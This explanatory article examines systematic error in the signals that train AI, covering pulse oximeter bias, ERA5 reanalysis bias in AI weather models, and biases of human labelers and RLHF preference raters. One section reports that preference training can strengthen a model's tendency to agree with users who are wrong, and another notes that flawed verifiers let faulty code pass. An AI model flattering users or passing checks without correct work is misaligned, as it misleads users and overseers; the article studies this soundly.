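# Systematic Error in the Sensors, Labelers and Reward Raters That Train AI

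## What is a systematic error, and why treat a rater as a measuring instrument?

Systematic error is the part of a measurement's error that stays the same, or varies in a predictable way, when someone repeats the measurement. It matters in AI because models learn from recorded readings, such as temperatures, blood test results, labels that people attach to pictures, judgments about which of two answers is better, and scores that other programs compute. Developers train a model to match these readings or to maximize them. If the readings are consistently off in one direction, the model can learn that error, and more readings of the same kind do not remove it.

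Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The first is the measurand, which JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement". The new wording requires analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to state it when they publish the result, according to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the revision.

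JCGM's *2.16 measurement error* defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. A laboratory can calculate the error if the reference is a standard whose value it knows almost exactly, but if the reference is an unknown true value, the size of the error is unknown too. Either way, the error has two parts. Random error, or noise, varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and JCGM adds that its average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error, according to JCGM, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". JCGM defines bias as an estimate of the systematic error, but statisticians and machine-learning researchers mostly use the word for the systematic error itself.

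An instrument has good trueness if the average of infinitely many readings would be close to the reference value. JCGM's *2.14 measurement trueness* relates the term only to systematic error. An instrument has good precision if repeated readings are close to one another, even if they are far from the reference value. JCGM's *2.15 measurement precision* warns against using "precision" to mean accuracy. Calibration, as JCGM describes it, requires standards of known value and takes two steps. The operator first measures the standards and records how the instrument's indications relate to their known values, then uses that relation to turn later indications into results.

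### A scale that reads 30 grams high

A simple model covers most of what follows:

reading = true value + bias + noise

The bias may depend on the item, but the simplest case is a constant bias. Suppose a scale reads 30 g high on everything, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 20 g. Its readings for a 1,000 g bag of flour will scatter around 1,030 g. Statisticians summarize the total error as the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For the mean of n independent readings, it is √(30² + 20²/n). Averaging more readings reduces the random part of the error but not the bias, so the error is about 36 g for one reading, 32 g for the mean of four, and still about 30 g for the mean of a hundred.

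The hundred readings also look more accurate than they are. Their mean has a standard error of only 2 g, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 1,026 to 1,034 g, far from the true weight. A cruder scale with no bias and a spread of 60 g has a typical error of 60 g on a single reading, against 36 g for the biased scale. The cruder scale is slightly better once the user averages four readings, and after a hundred its error is 6 g against 30 g. Datasets for training AI are large, so their builders are usually in the same position as the person with a hundred readings, and trueness matters more to them than precision.

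A constant offset is the mildest form of bias because it cancels when you compare two bags on the same scale, and one subtraction corrects it. A scale that reads 3% high is more awkward because its error grows with the weight, from 30 g at one kilogram to 60 g at two. Similarly, a grader who takes a point off every essay doesn't change their ranking, but one who adds a point for length does.

Bias can also drift. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, study clinical laboratories, where analyzers, reagents and control samples change from week to week. They split systematic error into a constant component, which a correction can remove, and a component that varies with time, which a fixed correction cannot. The square of the spread that a laboratory sees over months equals the square of the same-day spread plus the square of the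 spread of the bias. If the flour scale has a same-day spread of 20 g and its bias wanders by 15 g, the long-run spread is 25 g. Not all of that is noise, because readings from one day share that day's bias, and averaging a thousand of them would not remove it. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss want the VIM to distinguish the two components, which it does not yet do. Their general point, that whether an error averages out depends on what changes between one repeat and the next, also applies to raters.

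### Four suppliers of training signals

Scientists treated people as instruments long before computing. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Neville Maskelyne, found that an assistant's times for stars crossing a telescope's wires consistently differed from his own. Astronomers later called such differences between observers the "personal equation". AI developers now rely on several kinds of observers, including people.

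| Supplier | One reading | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and records | A blood-oxygen value, a billing code | The model takes it as an input or learns to predict it |
| Human labelers | "Spam", "tumor present" | Training pushes the model's output toward the label |
| Preference raters | Answer A is better than answer B | The comparisons shape a reward, and the reward shapes the model |
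| Automatic raters | A score, a verdict, a passed test | Developers use it as the reward, or to choose training examples |

Bias in sensor readings and labels affects the model directly. The training procedure computes how far the model's output is from the recorded value and adjusts the model to reduce the gap, using the recorded value as the truth even when it is biased.

Labels fit the vocabulary of metrology imperfectly. JCGM's *2.1 measurement* excludes nominal properties, such as whether a picture shows a cat, so a labeler who types "cat" is not strictly measuring anything. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modeling a hidden quantity, each labeler's tendency to label a given item correctly. This tendency is the sum of the item's difficulty, the labeler's stable habits and passing circumstances such as fatigue, and a formula converts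 it into a probability. Bias in categories then appears as lopsided mistakes, as when a labeler calls foxes dogs far more often than dogs foxes. Having one person relabel a picture many times does not remove the error caused by that person's habits, but averaging over many labelers with different habits can. Neither method removes an error caused by something in the picture that misleads every labeler.

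Preference raters supply the signal for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines in four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they train a reward model to give any output a score that fits the rankings. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

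Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. But a rater's preference gives limited information, because the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and the researchers reduced each rating to A or B before training the reward model.

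The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for getting from such choices to scores. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of one point raises the better-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so an offset common to all answers cancels, just as a scale's constant error cancels when you compare the weights of two bags of flour. The probabilities reflect raters' occasional carelessness, but a consistent bias that varies with the answer becomes part of the score. Suppose raters treat every long answer as if it were one point better than it is. They will then pick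 a long answer over a short one of equal quality 73% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices well will award a point for length.

Once trained, the reward model is itself an automatic rater, and it keeps whatever it learned from the people who trained it. Another automatic rater is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that such judges are neutral, interchangeable instruments whose quirks cancel out with enough data. It proposes a statistical model that gives each judge its own severity and preferences, for instance about the order in which answers appear.

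Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a verifier. The language model writes an answer, the verifier checks it by running unit tests on the code or comparing the final number with an answer key, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Many verifiers have no noise, since the same program gets the same result on every run. Their precision is perfect, but their trueness may still be poor. If the tests never try an empty input, a program that crashes only on empty inputs will pass every time.

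### What is a rater measuring?

Even a physical measurement can be wrong because it measures a quantity other than the intended one, which is called the measurand. The VIM's example is a steel rod whose length is specified at 20 °C but measured in a room at 23 °C. The rod is longer at 23 °C by about 35 micrometers per meter, so a careful reading is too high for the specified length. An engineer can correct this error because a known law of thermal expansion relates the length at 23 °C to the length at 20 °C.

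With a preference rater the gap is wider and there is no such law. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a business plan. Answer A praises the plan, answer B points out that it leaves out the rent, and the rater prefers A. This choice may be an accurate reading of the rater's taste, but it is probably a wrong reading of the user's interest, and it is a wrong reading of factual quality if the rent really is missing. Until someone specifies which of these quantities the comparison should measure, there is no reference value to subtract, so the size of the rater's error is undefined.

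Developers have chosen different measurands, often without saying so. Coyne distinguishes them by the role that raters play. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may collectively have the authority to decide how the system should behave. On Coyne's reading, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, belongs in the first group. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and when hiring labelers they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. If a rater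 disagrees with the researchers about a borderline joke, the disagreement is therefore an error in the first project but useful information in the second.

The analogy with instruments is weakest where raters have the authority to decide the answer. Their vote does not estimate an independent correct answer, although Coyne adds that the result must still be a reasonable view of, say, harmfulness. The remaining errors are mostly in counting and sampling, such as a misclick or a panel that does not represent the people it stands for.

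Vague instructions make matters worse because they let each rater choose a measurand. InstructGPT's labelers were to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that a labeler could tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about "helpful", which means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of these raters may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal that they are measuring different things. Averaging their scores is like averaging the flour's weight with its volume. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should establish what the ratings measure before debating how to combine them. Metrologists call the limit set by a loose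 description definitional uncertainty. JCGM defines it as the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of a given measurand can achieve in practice, so better raters cannot get below it.

Stating the measurand also makes it possible to tell an error from a difference of opinion. In one example from Chew and colleagues, a labeler without medical knowledge twice marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The labeler is consistent but wrong, because the task is to judge whether the claim is true. In another example, two labelers consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. If the task is to record personal judgment, neither has erred. For tasks of this second kind, Chew and colleagues replace the single true value in the model with one for each labeler, made up of a shared reading of the item plus that person's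 stable departure from it. An error is then a label that fails to express the labeler's own view.

Chew and colleagues tested both definitions on the same data. Four labelers had judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later the same people reviewed the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. When they counted only the labels that a labeler had given and later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Errors varied more between items than between labelers under the first definition, but nearly all of the variation was between labelers under the second.

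The ninefold figure should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the labels, and there were only four labelers. The consensus is also a doubtful reference, because it includes any mistake that most of the labelers share. But the reversal is hard to explain unless much of what looked like error on the ambiguous items was opinion that the labelers stood by.

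The same problem arises in RLHF data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a count in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public datasets record one rater's choice for each comparison or merge several choices into a consensus label, and a reward model trained on that label cannot recover the disagreement.

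## What do models learn from sensors and records that are consistently wrong?

It is clearer what a sensor should measure than what a rating should measure. Blood oxygen has an agreed definition and a reliable laboratory test, so a pulse oximeter that shows 93% when the true value is 87% is wrong. What a model learns from such errors depends on whether the readings are its inputs or its targets. Oximeter readings are inputs when a model uses vital signs to predict deaths, which are recorded separately. A constant offset then does little harm, because the model learns which outcomes follow a displayed 93%. An offset that differs between patients does more harm, because the same 93% can then mean different true oxygen levels. If the biased values are the targets, as when a model is trained to predict the weather record ERA5, training pushes the model toward the wrong values.

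### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a reading

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood carrying oxygen. The reference method, blood-gas analysis, requires a blood sample from an artery.

The clip shines red light (660 nm) and infrared light (940 nm) through the finger. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than hemoglobin with oxygen, and somewhat less of the infrared. Skin, bone and veins absorb most of the light, but each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger and dims the light a little more. This pulsing part makes up only 2–5% of the total absorption, according to Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. The device compares the pulsing part with the steady part at each wavelength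 and converts the result into a percentage:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R

Manufacturers find the constants C₁ and C₂ by comparing R with blood-gas values from volunteers. With illustrative values of 110 for C₁ and 25 for C₂, an R of 0.80 gives a saturation of 90%.

The divisions cancel the effect of skin only if the light has a single wavelength, as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) point out in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. In that case, a pigment that blocks 40% of the red light reduces the pulsing and steady parts by the same factor, and R stays the same. But oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose light typically spreads over more than 20 nm, and the skin pigment melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly. The red light that gets through dark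 skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This lowers R, which raises the reading. In the example above, a fall in R from 0.80 to 0.76 would raise the reading from 90% to 91%.

Two experiments support this account. In live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment makes red-light absorption respond less to changes in oxygen. In a pilot study with human volunteers, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* found that LED oximeters read progressively higher on dark skin than on light skin as oxygen fell. A laser prototype, whose light has a much narrower band, showed almost no difference. Al-Halawani and colleagues suspect that differences in how skin scatters light also contribute to the error, because the standard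 conversion from R to saturation ignores them.

Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of people in the usual calibration group have light skin. Calibrating mostly on dark-skinned volunteers instead would not solve the problem, because the devices would then read too low on light skin.

In 2020, physicians at the University of Michigan reported that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. They compared reassuring oximeter readings of 92–96% with blood-gas values taken within ten minutes. In their own hospital, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second dataset, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

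A gap of this size can arise without a large bias. Benner and colleagues start from pooled estimates in which oximeters read too high by an average of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients. The spread of the errors is 4.48 points for Black patients and 3.80 for white patients. If the errors follow a bell curve, 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients with a reading of 94% have a true saturation below 88%. The extra bias alone would raise the 7% to only about 10%, and the larger spread accounts for the rest. Small errors matter here because many patients are close to the cutoff.

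Race is only a rough proxy for skin color, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 intensive-care patients in England for *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). They tested five oximeters that the health service had lent to people at home during the pandemic. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin, depending on the device. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% between 2.3 and 7.1 times as often for patients with darker skin as for patients with lighter skin.

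### Two models that differ in one input

If a hospital uses these readings in a predictive model, the error may or may not affect the predictions, since the model also uses many other facts about the patient. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) isolated the error's effect by training pairs of models whose data differed in only one column. One model in each pair received the oximeter value, and the other received a blood-gas value taken from the same patient within five minutes. The data contained 163,396 such pairs of readings from 34,252 patients, drawn from three databases of American intensive-care stays. The models predicted death in hospital and two measures of organ failure. The researchers divided the patients into ten groups and tested each model on patients left out of its training data.

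The clearest result was that, among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model missed more deaths with oximeter values than with blood-gas values. Recall, the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted, was 0.59 with oximeter values and 0.63 with blood-gas values. The falsely high readings made patients look healthier than they were. Overall accuracy in this group was nevertheless higher with the oximeter, because most patients survive and a model that predicts survival more readily is right more often, even if it misses more deaths. The area under the curve (AUC), which reflects how well a model ranks patients by risk, barely changed, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy or AUC would not have noticed the problem.

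This experiment is good evidence that a falsely high reading leads a model to miss deaths, but weaker evidence about bias from skin color. Martins and colleagues formed the group by selecting cases in which the oximeter had read high, so it includes both chance and systematic errors. A noisy oximeter with no bias would probably have produced a similar drop. Indeed, where the oximeter read too low, the oximeter model had the higher recall. Comparing patients by race avoids this selection, but the results were mixed. Performance for Black patients did not differ significantly between the two models, although hidden low oxygen was more common among them (3.8%, against 2.8% of white patients). For Asian patients, a combined score for recall and false alarms fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on one task, but there were only 605 of them. The models also had more than twenty other inputs, including a score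 for lung function, which could offset some of the oximeter's errors.

Models can also learn unintended information from a sensor's bias. *Bias in vital signs* describes models that guessed patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Their AUC was 0.72 when saturation came from an oximeter and 0.60 when it came from an arterial line (0.5 is chance). A model could in principle use this information to correct part of the offset, but it could equally use it to treat groups differently for other reasons.

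Martins and colleagues could detect the harm because deaths were recorded independently of the oximeter. Other medical models depend on it more heavily. In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a model on oximeter data alone to warn of low blood oxygen during surgery, and it did better than anesthesiologists who had all the data from the operating room. If the developers of such a system also define "low oxygen" by the oximeter, a patient whose oxygen saturation is 87% but whose device shows 93% counts as a healthy case in both training and testing. A model that gives no warning for that patient is then scored as correct.

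### ERA5, a record that is partly a forecast

Weather forecasting has this problem on a global scale. Most AI forecasting models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten leading models, and ERA5 is the main source for all ten.

ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means that it combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere, in this case a version of ECMWF's forecasting system from 2016. The system makes a short forecast and then moves it toward the measurements from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. In its simplest form, the correction is

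analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

where the weight K is between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the system's designers trust each source. Suppose that the forecast is 1 °C too cold and the observation is right. With K at 0.8, the analysis is 0.2 °C too cold, and with K at 0.1, it is 0.9 °C too cold. Where there are no observations, the model's full error remains.

An AI model trained on this record takes the atmosphere at one moment as input and learns to predict ERA5's values some hours later, so it also learns the biases of the older physical model. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) call this dependency "model-of-a-model" in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact*. Rainfall is especially prone to these biases because ERA5 takes it mostly from the model's physics instead of measurements. Mozaffari and colleagues also cite temperature errors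 in the Ethiopian highlands, and drying trends in the southern and central Amazon that appear in reanalyses but not in observations. Measurements correct the physical model least in regions with few weather stations, and many of these regions are poor.

The best-documented fault in ERA5 is that its lower-stratosphere temperatures are too low for 2000 to 2006. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a physical model that is too cold at that height and to the weights ECMWF used to combine the model with observations. ECMWF had tuned those weights for a recent period, when satellites supplied plenty of accurate temperature data from the bending of GPS signals. Such data were scarce before 2006, and with the same weights the remaining observations could not correct the model's error enough.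 ECMWF reran those seven years with the weights it had used for 1979–1999 and published the result as ERA5.1.

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, used this repaired record to train ECMWF's AI model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. For the affected years, they replaced ERA5's upper levels, from a pressure of 300 hPa (about 9 km) upward, with ERA5.1. They describe the fault as a warm bias, but the analysis by Simmons and colleagues clearly shows it was cold. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) tried the same replacement and warned that joining two records may create a break in the data, which could offset the benefit for a model with few training examples.

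Rainfall errors in ERA5 may carry over to AI models trained on it. ERA5 has too much light and moderate rain and too little heavy rain, as *AtmoRep* (2023) notes. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, found a similar pattern in three AI models during the Indian monsoon, with too much weak rain and too little moderate and heavy rain compared with rain gauges. The forecasts were also closer to ERA5 than to the gauges. Inheritance from ERA5 is a plausible explanation but not the only one, because models trained to minimize squared error tend to smooth out extremes even when their data are perfect.

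### Scoring a model against its own training record

Developers usually test these models against ERA5 as well. Schloer and colleagues use it as the truth for everything except tropical cyclones. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train their AI components only on ERA5 and scores the models against ERA5. It acknowledges that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends.

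Suppose that the average temperature in a valley is 20 °C but ERA5 gives 18.5 °C. Scored against ERA5, a model that has learned the offset has an average error of zero, while a model that predicts the correct temperature has an error of 1.5 °C. The score hides the bias and ranks the worse model first. Developers hold back some years for testing to check that a model has not memorized its data, but this can reveal the bias only if the bias is different in those years. Schloer and colleagues tested on 2007–2011, when the new satellite data had largely corrected ERA5's cold bias in the stratosphere, so a model that had learned that bias from 2000–2006 could have looked too cold in the test.

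The choice of reference data can decide which model scores best. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested AI models trained on ECMWF's operational analysis, the record of the weather that the center produces for its daily forecasts, which is more detailed than ERA5. The AI models clearly beat ECMWF's physical model in the mountains when scored against that analysis, but lost most of their lead when scored against ERA5. The forecasts were the same, but ERA5 smooths out temperature differences between peaks and valleys, so the detail the models had learned counted as error. Researchers often match the test data to the training data to avoid penalizing models for such differences. This is a reasonable way to compare how well models learned their records, but it doesn't measure how well those records match the weather.

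Ground stations provide a more independent test. Gupta and colleagues compared seven AI models with 458 Indian weather stations and found temperature and wind errors 15–45% larger than when they compared the models with ERA5. Six of the seven models had their smallest errors against ERA5. The exception, Microsoft's Aurora, was trained on many datasets and had its smallest errors against ECMWF's operational forecasts.

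Not all of the 15–45% is bias in ERA5, because a station measures one spot, while a value in these models describes a grid square about 25 km wide. The two can differ even if both are correct. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), ERA5 had a typical wind error of 2.71 m/s at the stations studied, and a regional record with finer detail had 2.41 m/s. An AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore have zero error against ERA5 and an error of 2.71 m/s at the stations. To work out how much each source contributes to such a gap, researchers need further independent measurements, such as those from a third system for measuring wind. Stations have biases too. Gupta and colleagues found that the AI models forecast slightly more monsoon rain than the Indian gauges recorded, and they think the most likely reason is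 that the gauges recorded too little.

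## Which mistakes do human labelers and preference raters make consistently?

Researchers study human raters' errors by changing one feature of an answer, or one circumstance of the rating, and seeing whether the ratings change, because they cannot trace those errors the way physicists trace a pulse oximeter's error through its optics. Most of the consistent errors they have found have one of four causes. Raters cannot check everything they have to judge. They like some features of an answer regardless of its quality. Their beliefs about the AI, and perhaps their feelings, affect their choices. Instructions and rating forms can push them toward an answer, or make them give one when they have no opinion.

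### Errors that raters do not notice

Developers often ask raters for a single overall judgment of an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what such a judgment captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

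The raters either did not care much about factual errors or did not notice them, and a second experiment shows that they missed most of them. Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 new answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive or to use simple or complex language, or gave no instruction about style. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, while separate groups rated each answer's overall quality, assertiveness and complexity. The three researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

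| Style of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. If the researchers are right, a developer who used the crowdworkers' marks to choose the more accurate style would choose the less accurate one. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers' marks. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

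The researchers' figures are uncertain because they rest on about 60 answers per style, and the people who checked those answers knew what the experiment was about. The fall in the crowdworkers' marks, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is more certain because it rests on up to 300 answers per style. If the crowdworkers were unbiased, that fall would mean the assertive answers were more accurate than the cautious ones, but the researchers' check suggests they were less accurate. The experiment also weakens the earlier regression. If crowdworkers miss most factual errors, their marks are a poor record of which texts were wrong, and a regression on those marks will understate how much raters mind an error once they see it.

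Lack of time partly explains this. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which anyone can see at a glance.

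But time cannot be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers also overlooked repetition in assertive answers, and spotting repetition takes no research. They marked repetition in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. An overall impression of an answer seems to influence how people judge its parts, which psychologists call a halo effect. The first experiment also supports this. Hosking and colleagues had mixed in answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

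Giving raters more time and better pay may not be enough to prevent their mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each option, read an answer by GPT-4, stated their confidence again, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final judgment. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

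After all this work, the participants were right 73–74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, their research made them more confident in its answer. This happened even in the group that received a $15 bonus per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found a source for one claim in GPT-4's answer may have counted it in favor of the whole answer.

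Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead GPT-4 may also have misleading evidence online, so an honest search would lead people to the same wrong answer even if they had never seen GPT-4's. Ten people answered the questions without AI help. Their scores averaged 73% but ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. This sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer brought both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own accuracy. If raters defer to a model in this way, their labels repeat its mistakes, and training on those labels cannot correct them.

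One remedy had a partial effect. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants AI-written arguments for both options before they questioned a language model. When the model was wrong, this group was right more often than the other half. But its overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the researchers had not planned the comparison that showed the benefit.

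### Features that raters like

Some features of an answer raise its rating even when the rater has no factual question to settle. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers that people rated as more assertive or more complex also received higher quality scores from other people, with correlations of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. The correlations do not show which causes which, because a good answer may simply sound more assured. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers chose them. Answers written under instructions to be assertive or complex scored slightly higher than answers with no style instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. However, the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the length at which repetition became a problem.

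Raters also prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win in existing human preference data, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). This preference is a bias when the user is wrong, or when the answer gives up a sound judgment to please. If a user correctly writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an answer that agrees should beat one that does not. Some of the bias may come from a failure to check, because a rater who does not know the fact may take the user's word for it. Reinforcement learning on these ratings can then strengthen the model's tendency to agree with users.

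Raters also seem to like familiar wording, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They attribute it to well-known findings in cognitive psychology. To put a number on familiarity, they use a base model, which is a language model before any training on human preferences, and take the probability it gives to an answer. They then write the reward that raters express as

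reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, only quality counts. Suppose instead that α is 0.2 and that one of two equally good answers is ten times as probable as the other. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the more predictable answer leads by 0.46 points, and under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 61% of the time.

To measure α, researchers need pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how typical they are. According to Analytics Vidhya, a data-science site, Zhang and colleagues used nearly 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings, and found that annotators preferred the more typical answer 17–19% more often even when both were equally correct. Without matching for correctness, typical answers might win because they are right more often. Even with matching, some of the preference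 may not be a mistake, because typical wording is often clearer and raters can reasonably reward clarity.

This bias does the most harm when many different answers would be equally good, as with a request for a joke or a poem. Zhang and colleagues largely blame it for mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving nearly the same few answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that a reward model would keep the bias even if it estimated raters' preferences perfectly. But it also found that mode collapse is not inevitable, since fine-tuned models could give answers that were more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

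### What raters believe and how they feel

Raters who compare two recordings of a robot or a car may judge the recordings themselves or what this machine should learn to do. The difference matters when the machine is clumsy. For example, a perfect driver should take a short road along the edge of a cliff, but a driver who sometimes swerves should take the longer road inland. A rater who overestimates the machine's skill will therefore teach it to take risks it cannot handle.

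*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about how well a car drives change their choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015).

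The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had only 46 people, because the researchers dropped 113 of their 259 participants in quality checks and then removed a few more to equalize the groups. They also counted only choices participants made with extreme confidence. The experiment is fair evidence that beliefs about a system can change preferences, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary rating work, where raters don't watch crashes first.

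Whether the change is an error depends on what the video shows. If the car does drift and crash, the people who saw this gave the more useful ratings. In a simulation by the same researchers, an agent had to cross a grid with cliffs while making random moves at a fixed rate. When the rate was 50%, the agent averaged −7.4 points if it was trained on preferences that took the random moves into account, and −8.5 if it was trained on preferences that assumed perfect control. Preferences based on the true rate usually, though not always, produced the best results. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend telling raters about a system's known limits.

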